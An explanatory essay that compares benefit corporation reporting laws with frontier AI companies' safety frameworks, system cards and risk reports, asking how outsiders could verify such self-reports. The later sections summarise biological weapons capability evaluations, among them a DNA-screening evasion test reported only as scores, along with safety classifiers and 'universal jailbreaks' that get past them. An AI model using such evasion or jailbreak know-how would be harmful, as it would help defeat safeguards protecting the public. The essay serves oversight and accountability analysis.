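# Benefit Corporation Reports and Frontier AI Safety Disclosures: What Makes Self-Reporting Verifiable

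## Two ways companies report on their service to the public

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form requires its directors to weigh a public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. The law also requires it to produce regular benefit reports, in which it describes the public benefit it pursued and assesses its progress. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, publish documents about the dangers of the technology and what they do about them. These documents are called safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and the law now requires some of them.

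Benefit corporation reports and frontier AI safety disclosures are both self-reports. The company that did the work also describes it, and usually assesses it too. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, are benefit corporations that also publish safety documents. This lets readers compare the two kinds of report and ask how an outsider would find out if a given statement were untrue.

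### Why a company with investors would bind itself

*How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations* (Clark and Babson, 2012) argues that companies that want to serve the public need a legal duty to do so, because directors without one had reason to fear that shareholders would sue them. This is the view of the movement's own lawyers (Clark drafted the early statutes). In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. A Delaware court applied a similar idea in 2010 to craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a free community service. They had adopted a defensive share plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from taking control after their deaths and changing the site's character. The court ruled against the plan,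 holding that directors of a for-profit Delaware company cannot use such a device to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

Thirty-three states already had constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, suppliers or the local community. Delaware, the legal home of more than half of America's publicly traded companies, had none. These statutes also don't require directors to consider those interests, so they are little help to a founder who has sold most of her shares and wants the next board to keep to the mission. A duty that shareholders can enforce in court binds later directors too, until the shareholders vote to give up benefit corporation status.

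Clark and Babson had a second reason, which bears more directly on reporting. So many firms called themselves green or responsible that customers and investors could not tell which ones actually were. A special legal status that required firms to report against an outside standard was supposed to make this easier to tell.

Chang (2024) argues in *Substance over Symbolism* that the fear of lawsuits is overblown. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave directors' everyday decisions alone if the directors acted in good faith and on good information, so an ordinary company can give to charity or pay its workers more without much legal risk. Chang reads the craigslist case as a dispute about shareholders' rights against those in control, with no general ruling on what companies are for. The argument seems right about ordinary decisions but is less convincing about the sale of a company,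 where Chang accepts that a duty to maximize shareholder value can arise, though courts seldom hold directors liable under it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, where Elon Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Had Twitter been a benefit corporation, the law could have required its board to consider more than the price. Chang's argument also concerns what directors *may* do, so it does little for a founder who wants to bind her successors.

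### From Maryland to Delaware

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in April 2010. Jamie Raskin, a state senator who sponsored it, argued that the businesses behind the BP oil spill, a mining disaster in West Virginia and the collapse of Wall Street had acted rationally within a model in which their only goal was profit (Capital News Service, *Maryland Legalizes Socially Conscious Businesses*, 2010). Vermont followed five weeks later, and by the end of 2011 New Jersey, Virginia, Hawaii, California and New York had laws too.

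B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, led the campaign and offered legislators a model law. It also certified companies for their social performance. In *HB 1009*, a briefing for Maryland's legislators, Weintraub (2010) described B Lab as an impartial third party, but Chang sees a conflict of interest between its two roles.

The benefit corporation form is now available in 42 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, an annual survey from New York University. Its spread has more or less stopped, and Mississippi's legislature has turned down a bill every year since 2017. The number of companies using the form is harder to establish. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, where only about 1,000 were in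 good standing in April 2026. The center could find no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which is probably one of the states with the most benefit corporations, so anyone checking whether companies there issue their reports would have trouble even finding out which ones owe them.

Delaware was late to adopt its own version of the benefit corporation, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Its law took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an online law casebook. B Lab's model law gives every benefit corporation the same broad purpose, a material positive impact on society and the environment. It also requires an annual report, posted on the company's website, that uses a third-party standard, meaning a measure of social and environmental performance written by an outside body. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC instead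 names one or more specific public benefits in its charter. Its directors must balance those benefits against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years, but the report need not be public or follow a third-party standard unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

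Supporters of the model law argued that a broad purpose guards against greenwashing because a company cannot pick one narrow good deed and neglect everything else. One could argue instead that a specific promise is easier for outsiders to hold a company to than a promise to benefit "society and the environment". But Delaware's wording doesn't limit how broad the "specific" benefit can be, and Anthropic's covers all of humanity.

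### A legal status and a private certificate

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps. B Corp certification is awarded by B Lab, a private organization, to companies that meet its standards of social and environmental performance. A company can be certified without being a benefit corporation (Chang's example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's), and many benefit corporations have never applied. More than 9,500 companies worldwide were certified in 2025, according to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification*. B Lab has since tightened the scheme by replacing its points score with minimum requirements, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*. Under the points score, a company could presumably make up for weakness in one area with strength in another.

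Someone outside a B Corp has at some point compared its conduct with a standard, but benefit corporation status involves no such comparison. B Lab points out that benefit corporations report on themselves and don't have to meet a performance standard. The letters "PBC" after a company's name therefore mean that its directors have a duty, but don't indicate how well they carry it out.

### What AI companies publish about safety

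A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks when they wrote rules for AI. Companies can and do rewrite these policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

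A system card describes a particular AI model, and the developer normally publishes it on the day the model is released. It lists the tests the developer ran, the risks found and the safeguards in place. System cards are a little older than safety frameworks; OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. They grew out of the model card, a much shorter fact sheet that researchers at Google had proposed some years earlier.

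In a risk report, a company argues for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose, given its safeguards. For example, if a system card recorded that a model failed a test, the company would have to explain in the risk report why it still thinks the model is safe enough to use. Risk reports are the newest of the three forms. Anthropic issued a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, has a section on risk reports, including their timing, redactions and outside review.

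### The AI companies that are benefit corporations

Two of the best-known AI developers are PBCs today. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and OpenAI's business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, has been one since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's board. Google DeepMind and Meta are ordinary for-profit businesses. Elon Musk's xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, xAI was still claiming the status in court a year later.

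Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed copies of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware, found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version includes a date or a quantity, and it is hard to think of an event in any one year that would clearly show the company had failed.

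To protect this purpose, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. That share had become a majority by the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The prospectus also gives the company's founders 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust may also ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in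 Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest public offering in history.

Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that all the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, end up settling conflicts in favor of financial interest. The Grunin Center describes a case that does not fit neatly with this view or the opposite one. Early in 2026, the US Department of War offered substantially similar contracts to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic refused over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an extra restriction of its own. The two companies had the same legal form but made opposite choices, and the Grunin Center concluded that the form had not worked as a constraint. If that is right, outsiders cannot infer a company's conduct from its legal status and have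 to rely on what it reports.

### Four questions to ask of any claim

The answers to the same four questions determine whether a benefit report or a system card is useful to an outsider.

1. Is the claim precise enough to be false?
2. Can someone outside management see the evidence?
3. May that person publish what they find?
4. Does anything follow if the claim is false?

A disclosure that passes the first three questions is verifiable, meaning that someone with access to the evidence and freedom to publish could show it was false if it were. At the other extreme, a decorative disclosure would read much the same whether or not the company had done what it describes. The fourth question is about whether the company has much reason to care about being caught.

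Suppose an AI company writes, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do, and we work closely with leading experts so that our models benefit everyone." The statement doesn't specify what the company would have to do, or fail to do, to make it untrue. One phone call to a professor might count as working with experts. Even an investigator with full access to the company would not know what to look for, so the other three questions don't apply. The statement is decorative even if the people who wrote it were sincere, because a careless company could have published it unchanged.

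Now suppose the company writes: "Before we released the model on 3 March, two testers from an outside laboratory spent ten working days with a version that had no safeguards, and in 4 of 60 attempts they obtained usable instructions for making a nerve agent." This could be false in half a dozen places, among them the date, the number of days and the number of successes. It passes the first question easily. (It could still mislead, if the testers had asked for the 60 easiest attempts to block. The questions are better at catching false statements than at catching omissions.)

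The wording doesn't answer the other three questions. At least two people outside management, the testers, saw the results, and they still have the evidence if the company let them keep their records. Whether they may publish it depends on their contract. If the true figure was 14 and they signed an agreement not to discuss the work, the false figure can stand for years even though two outsiders know it is wrong. If they are free to speak and do so, the company might face a fine, a shareholder lawsuit or just brief bad publicity, depending on which laws apply to the document and who has the right to invoke them.

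## What the law requires in a benefit report

The law partly determines how much an outsider can check in a benefit report, because it sets what the company must include. Most states with benefit corporation laws took their list of required contents from B Lab's model law, while Delaware wrote its own shorter list. In *Rising to Their Full Potential*, a law review article on benefit corporation disclosure, Horton (2019) uses New York's law as a typical example of those that follow the model.

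### The report item by item

New York's rules are in section 1708 of its Business Corporation Law, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw. Every year, the company must write a narrative describing how it pursued general public benefit (the model law's broad purpose) and how much of that benefit it created. If its charter also names a specific benefit, such as preserving the environment, the narrative must cover that in the same way.

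The wording usefully separates effort from result. A company that trains former prisoners has to describe both the training and how much good it did. But the law sets no unit for the "extent" of a benefit, so "our program changed many lives" would arguably be enough. Horton quotes the law professor J. Haskell Murray on the 2013 report of King Arthur Flour, a Vermont baking company. Murray considered the report one of the most professional and detailed. The company reported that it produced "some solid waste" and had started a new recycling system, but gave no quantity for either. It also reported donating $100,000 in "dollars, goods, and time". That figure could be false, but a reader could not tell how the company had valued the goods and the time.

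The narrative must also describe any circumstances that hindered the company from creating public benefit. This is the only item in New York's list that requires the company to report bad news, and it is weak because "circumstances" suggests things that happened to the company, such as a flood or a bankrupt supplier, more than things it chose to do. California's law is more direct. Under Corporations Code section 14621, the board must state whether, in its opinion, the company failed to pursue its public benefit purpose, and if so, how. A board that wanted to hide such a failure would have to put a false answer in writing. But the statement is about whether the company pursued its purpose, so directors whose project achieved nothing could truthfully say that they had pursued it.

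After the narrative, the company must assess its performance against a third-party standard that it chooses, and explain that choice. It must apply the standard as it did in earlier reports or give its reasons for any change. This consistency rule may be the most useful requirement for outsiders, because anyone with two years' reports can check it without access to the company. Unfortunately, New York only requires a company to keep its most recent report on its website, while California requires it to post all of them.

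The last two items on New York's list are what the company paid each director for serving as a director and the name of anyone who owns 5% or more of the shares. The company need not disclose the salary of a chief executive who also sits on the board, because it pays that salary for a different job.

Other states that follow the model add to this list. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Preparation of annual benefit report* requires the company to disclose any connection with the organization that wrote its third-party standard, including financial ties that might make the result less credible. New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report* requires the same disclosure and adds a rule about benefit directors. Some companies there have one, a board member with particular responsibility for the public benefit who writes a statement for the report. If that director resigns, refuses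 to stand again or loses the post, and writes to the company explaining why, the company must attach the letter to its report. Management writes most of the report, but this rule could require it to include a letter from a director who left in protest.

### Who gets the report, and what the public copy may omit

A New York benefit corporation must send its report to every shareholder within 120 days of the end of its financial year. It must also post the report on its website, if it has one, and file a copy with the state. It may omit directors' pay and "any financial or proprietary information" from both the posted and filed copies.

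That exception is broad. The section doesn't define proprietary information or require the company to mark omissions, so a reader of the public copy cannot tell whether anything is missing. Shareholders could compare it with their own version, but outsiders could not, and the state's copy may omit the same information. An AI company reporting under such a law might well treat its test results as proprietary.

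These laws do not require an independent check of the report or the assessment. New York's section does not mention an audit, and California's *Corporations Code section 14630* provides that the assessment "does not need to be audited or certified by a third party". Arizona has a similar clause. New Hampshire's statute provides that neither the report nor the assessment "shall be audited or certified by a third party", which, read literally, forbids an audit. This is probably a drafting error, since Arizona's otherwise very similar text only makes the audit optional. In all these states, the company may assess itself against a standard written by an outside body.

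### Delaware's section 366

Delaware's requirements fit into one subsection of the Delaware Code. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit in its charter and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting that benefit and those interests;
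- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- "objective factual information", based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
- an assessment of that success.

SPZ Legal's *Benefit Corporation Reporting*, a law firm's guide, illustrates the list with Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site. One of Kickstarter's objectives was to "help bring creative projects to life", and its standard was whether it created tools and resources that help people do this. The facts it reported included a publication that interviewed an artist every weekday and the 57,515 new projects that independent creators launched on the site in 2016. Anyone with access to Kickstarter's records could check that number, but it measures activity on the site and doesn't show how many of those projects would have failed without it. The standard is also so close to the objective that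 almost any new tool would count as progress.

Delaware's list is stricter than New York's in requiring a company to supply facts and tie them to its objectives. A New York company could write its whole narrative without a single figure. A Delaware company must also cover the interests of everyone it materially affects, which for most companies means employees, customers, suppliers and neighbors. A PBC that reported only on its chosen cause would leave out part of what the section requires.

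Section 366 doesn't require a board to report what went wrong or to use consistent standards, so the board can change its standards from one statement to the next without giving a reason. It also doesn't specify when the board must set its objectives, so a board could wait until it knew the results and then adopt objectives it had already met. Cooley GO, a guide from the law firm Cooley, advises companies to set objectives and measures when they become PBCs, but the statute doesn't require this.

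Cooley's lawyers have seen statements written as formal notices, informal letters from the chief executive and slide decks for investors. Early-stage companies tend to do the minimum and send the statement only to stockholders. The first statement may not be due until two years after incorporation. In the guide's example, a company incorporated on March 1, 2025 has until March 1, 2027 to deliver it.

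Only the company's charter or bylaws can require it to publish the statement or use a third-party standard, and they may also require more frequent reports or a third-party certificate. A company can do all of this voluntarily, but then it can also stop. A charter clause is harder to undo than a bylaw, because changing a charter generally takes a stockholder vote, while many boards can amend bylaws on their own. Delaware's legislature has revised other parts of its PBC law since 2013, including the rules on directors' duties and lawsuits, but not section 366.

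### Five states side by side

A law can leave a report's contents open and still require the company to publish it. Iowa's law, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets the board choose its own objectives and standards, much as Delaware's does. But Iowa companies must report every year and post all their reports online. A shareholder who asks for a missing report and doesn't get it within five business days can seek a court order. Unlike Delaware, Iowa doesn't require objective facts, but the company must give the basis for its assessment.

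Minnesota Statutes' *Annual Benefit Report* requires the company to file its report with the secretary of state before April 1 each year. The report must include the chief executive's signature and a certification that the board has approved it. According to Horton, the state publishes the reports online, so outsiders can find them all in one place. Minnesota companies that choose only a specific public benefit purpose, rather than a general one, don't need an outside standard.

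The table covers what each state's section on benefit reports requires.

| State | How often | Who must receive it | Public posting | State filing | Outside standard | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yearly | Shareholders | Latest report, on company website | Yes | Required | Not mentioned |
| California | Yearly | Shareholders | All reports, on company website | None | Required | Expressly not needed |
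| Iowa | Yearly | Shareholders | All reports, on company website | None | Only if charter, bylaws or board choose one | Not mentioned |
| Minnesota | Yearly | Secretary of state | By the state, online | Yes | Required for a general benefit purpose only | Expressly not needed |
| Delaware | At least every two years | Stockholders | Only if charter or bylaws require it | None | Only if charter or bylaws require it | Not mentioned; charter or bylaws may require certification |

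### What Delaware's choice means for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in California, but Delaware's rules apply to their benefit reports because they incorporated there. If they were California benefit corporations, they would have to publish a report every year and measure themselves against an outside standard. In an article on OpenAI's new structure, Tufts University's Fletcher School stated that a public benefit corporation must issue an annual report to its shareholders and the public, but Delaware law does not require this.

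Anthropic's charter already named a public benefit in 2021, so by Cooley's count the company had to give its stockholders a first statement in 2023 and a second in 2025. Delaware law did not give anyone else a right to see either statement.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, and in its foreword the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises a new one every year. Delaware law doesn't require the report to be public or yearly. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws do, the company could return to a private statement every two years without violating section 366. This is less of a worry than it would have been a year ago, because Anthropic is now listed on the stock market. Members of the public can buy a share and receive the statement as stockholders, so its contents would soon become widely known.

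The board still controls the report's contents after the listing. Anthropic's web page for the report, *Public Benefit Report*, sets out five "pillars", among them "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". Delaware law permits objectives this broad, and the board also decides what counts as progress towards them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by the Associated Press before the listing, warned that people immersed in Silicon Valley's view of AI might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Her worry applies to sincere directors as much as cynical ones, because a board that believes its product is good for humanity may choose measures that are unlikely to show otherwise.

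OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025, so by Cooley's count its first statement is due by October 2027. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's charter makes its charitable mission the public benefit it must pursue. The statement will therefore have to cover that mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. As long as OpenAI Group's shares are not publicly traded, it has far fewer stockholders than Anthropic.

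OpenAI's charter contains one duty that goes well beyond the Delaware statute. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) records that on safety and security issues, the board may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule governs how directors decide but doesn't require them to disclose what they decided. Still, it shows that regulators with enough leverage can get a PBC to accept stricter terms than Delaware's. They could use the same leverage to add a duty to publish benefit reports, or to have someone certify them.

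### Should the law fix the contents?

Papers accompanying the bill that New York's legislature considered in 2011 described "higher standards of transparency" through annual reporting to shareholders and the public. One argument for Delaware's flexible approach is that its reports are for stockholders, who in a young company may be a few dozen people who know the founders. Cooley says the flexibility makes it easy for companies with few staff to start with a simple letter and move to recognized standards as they grow. A fixed list of items would also suit some firms badly, because a food company and a software company do good in different ways.

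Horton thinks both approaches have failed but mostly criticizes New York's. Its list gives companies so little guidance that no two reports measure the same things in the same way. Patagonia reported an environmental score of 152 from B Lab, while Seventh Generation, which makes household products, reported that its greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by 32% since 2012. Nobody could tell from those figures which company was doing more for the environment. Horton also argues that vague reports keep investors away, but this argument is weaker because Horton assumes that investors would commit a large amount of capital if they had better information, and doesn't estimate how much.

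Horton proposes a federal form, the BC-1, that every benefit corporation would file each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would contain financial statements, executives' pay and a uniform set of social disclosures, and the public could read it on a government website. Shareholders, customers and employees could sue over missing forms or material misstatements, and the SEC could also act. Horton included small companies because Laureate Education was the only benefit corporation with publicly traded shares when the article appeared, so a rule for listed companies would have covered almost no benefit corporations. The SEC had not required Laureate to disclose anything extra for being a benefit corporation.

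Horton answers the objection that social impact is hard to measure by pointing out that accounting was also unsettled when Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933. American accountants adopted the six broad principles behind today's accounting rules only around that time, and the standards improved once disclosure was mandatory. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect measures. It is less convincing as a forecast that social measures will improve the same way, because accountants had money as a common unit. Horton also expects the form to cost companies about the same as the state reports it would replace, or less, which seems optimistic for a small firm that has never had to publish financial statements.

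A more awkward problem is that Horton does not specify what the social disclosures should contain. The proposal is for the SEC to develop them with existing organizations such as B Lab or the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, much as Congress borrowed from the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules in 1933. Horton offers no full list, but quotes suggestions from the scholars Ronnie Cohen and Gabriele Lingenfelter, including the percentage of revenue that comes from the stated benefit activities and the percentage of intended beneficiaries the company reaches.

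These measures would work well for ArtLifting, a Boston company in Horton's article that helps homeless people sell their art. It worked with 48 artists in 2013 and 120 in 2017, and five of the original 48 are no longer homeless. The same measures would reveal very little about Anthropic. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI, which is also what it sells, so it could report that nearly all its revenue comes from benefit activities and that its intended beneficiaries are all people. To be useful to outsiders, a standard form would need items written for AI companies, such as the dangerous abilities that testers found in each model and what the company did about them.

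## What safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports disclose

AI companies already publish much of this information in their safety documents. For example, a company's safety framework sets a capability threshold for the risk that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model to judge whether it has crossed that threshold, then describes the tests, the judgment and the safeguards in the model's system card. Anthropic made three such judgments between September and November 2026, on successive versions of Claude, its family of AI models.

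### Two thresholds for biological weapons

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a good framework into four parts: finding the risks, measuring them against a stated limit, choosing safeguards and establishing who makes decisions. An if-then rule connects the parts. If a model reaches a specified level of danger, safeguards of a specified strength must be in place, and a company that can't provide them should pause development or release until it can.

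Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. A model crosses CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

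Anthropic defines CB-2 more precisely than CB-1. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists, and a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. They also suggest comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless next to the one before it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that the wording, which dates from May 2026, now covers only replacing scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

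OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, which could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the "Critical" level, which could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, also needs safeguards during development. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds so that it has warning before a model reaches this one.

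These definitions all depend on words like "significantly" and "severe". None includes a test score, so each company still has to decide what result would meet the definition.

Anthropic's policy also lists the company's planned safeguards. For CB-1, these include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous conversations), rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against model theft. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. In a separate column, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

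### What the testers did

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organizations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* for version 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes the biology tests at length.

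Testers ran many of the tests on an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever its capabilities. Three automated tests covered known weapons.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | Plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
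| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer multiple-choice questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | Design DNA that assembles into a virus and gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | All five criteria met for all 10 viruses, by at least one method | All five met for 1 of 10 |

The model did far better than the experts on the multiple-choice questions, but differences of a few hundredths on that test mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the test, and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic published both sets of scores, so readers can see the reversal. It also plans to drop the DNA test because the automatic grading can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and fail one that might.

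For new weapons, Anthropic relied more on human experts in biological and chemical defense, who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

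The reviewers also found mistakes that could ruin a weapons project. The model got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, stated guesses about yields and doses as fact, and dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged it. Experts tended to catch these errors, while less knowledgeable users tended to carry them forward.

Another exercise gave more worrying results. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably distinguish their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible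 without the model.

This result is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace scarce experts. It's not conclusive, because the task was defensive and a plant pathologist with a PhD is much easier to find than one of a few hundred world-leading weapons specialists. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the exercise, since it could have left it out to make the card look more reassuring.

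### Three judgments in ten weeks

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, though it admitted that it was hard to be sure. This was easy to concede because the company had been applying the matching safeguards since 2025. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it with stronger protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

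The CB-2 threshold is harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains, but Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch.

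Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reached the same conclusion largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models' test results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify which weaknesses remained or whether Opus 5.5 had overcome any of the others.

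Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. In each, 16 participants worked for 16 hours. Thirteen in the virus exercise and 14 in the metals exercise said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

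Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. An outsider with Anthropic's records could check whether a feasibility score was really 3, but couldn't show that the overall judgment was wrong, because Anthropic hasn't said whether a 5 or a 7 would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

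Comparing each model with the last one can also miss modest changes that add up, which is why the 2023 comparison in the policy is useful. Anthropic began with a close call in June and has since judged three times that a new model differed only modestly from earlier ones. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, which is some evidence against a steady climb. Outsiders could judge the trend more easily if every card included the same test against the same fixed comparison.

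*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the CB-2 judgment relies heavily on tests that humans carry out. The results of such tests may be difficult for outsiders to verify. An outside laboratory with access to the model could rerun a multiple-choice test and compare scores. But if it assembled a new panel of experts and got a lower rating, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the model or the panel.

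### The safeguards that follow

Under a strict if-then rule, a model below CB-2 would get only the CB-1 safeguards. Anthropic judged that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had not crossed CB-2, but still gave them expanded filters that restrict advanced biology research. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies therefore make many decisions in a gray area between thresholds. It proposes adding warning levels there, based on whether a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. This seems sensible, because an outsider can't hold a company to a precaution that its framework doesn't require.

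The filters hinder legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all questions about toxins would block that research too, while a skilled attacker could describe dangerous work as ordinary drug development.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had reduced the filters' blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms. Virology and toxicology remained off limits. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the summary of the September card that Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards "we deployed with Claude Fable 5". Read alone, that phrase could mean Fable 5's launch filters or the looser ones in place by August. Safeguards can change without a new model,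 so a card that was accurate at release may soon be out of date.

### How a risk report differs

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. A risk report covers all the company's publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Each system card explains whether the new model changes the latest report's conclusion.

In the biology chapters of its February 2026 report, Anthropic follows the usual order of describing how an attacker might use a model, what current models can do and what safeguards are in place, then assessing the overall risk and looking ahead. One part covers "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. A test of the model's knowledge would not measure how often people find such tricks or how quickly the company fixes them.

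The August report shows why disclosures should cover safeguards separately from test results. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters did not run on conversations between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. Even if the tests in a system card from those eleven months were accurate, readers would still have had a false picture of how widely the filters applied.

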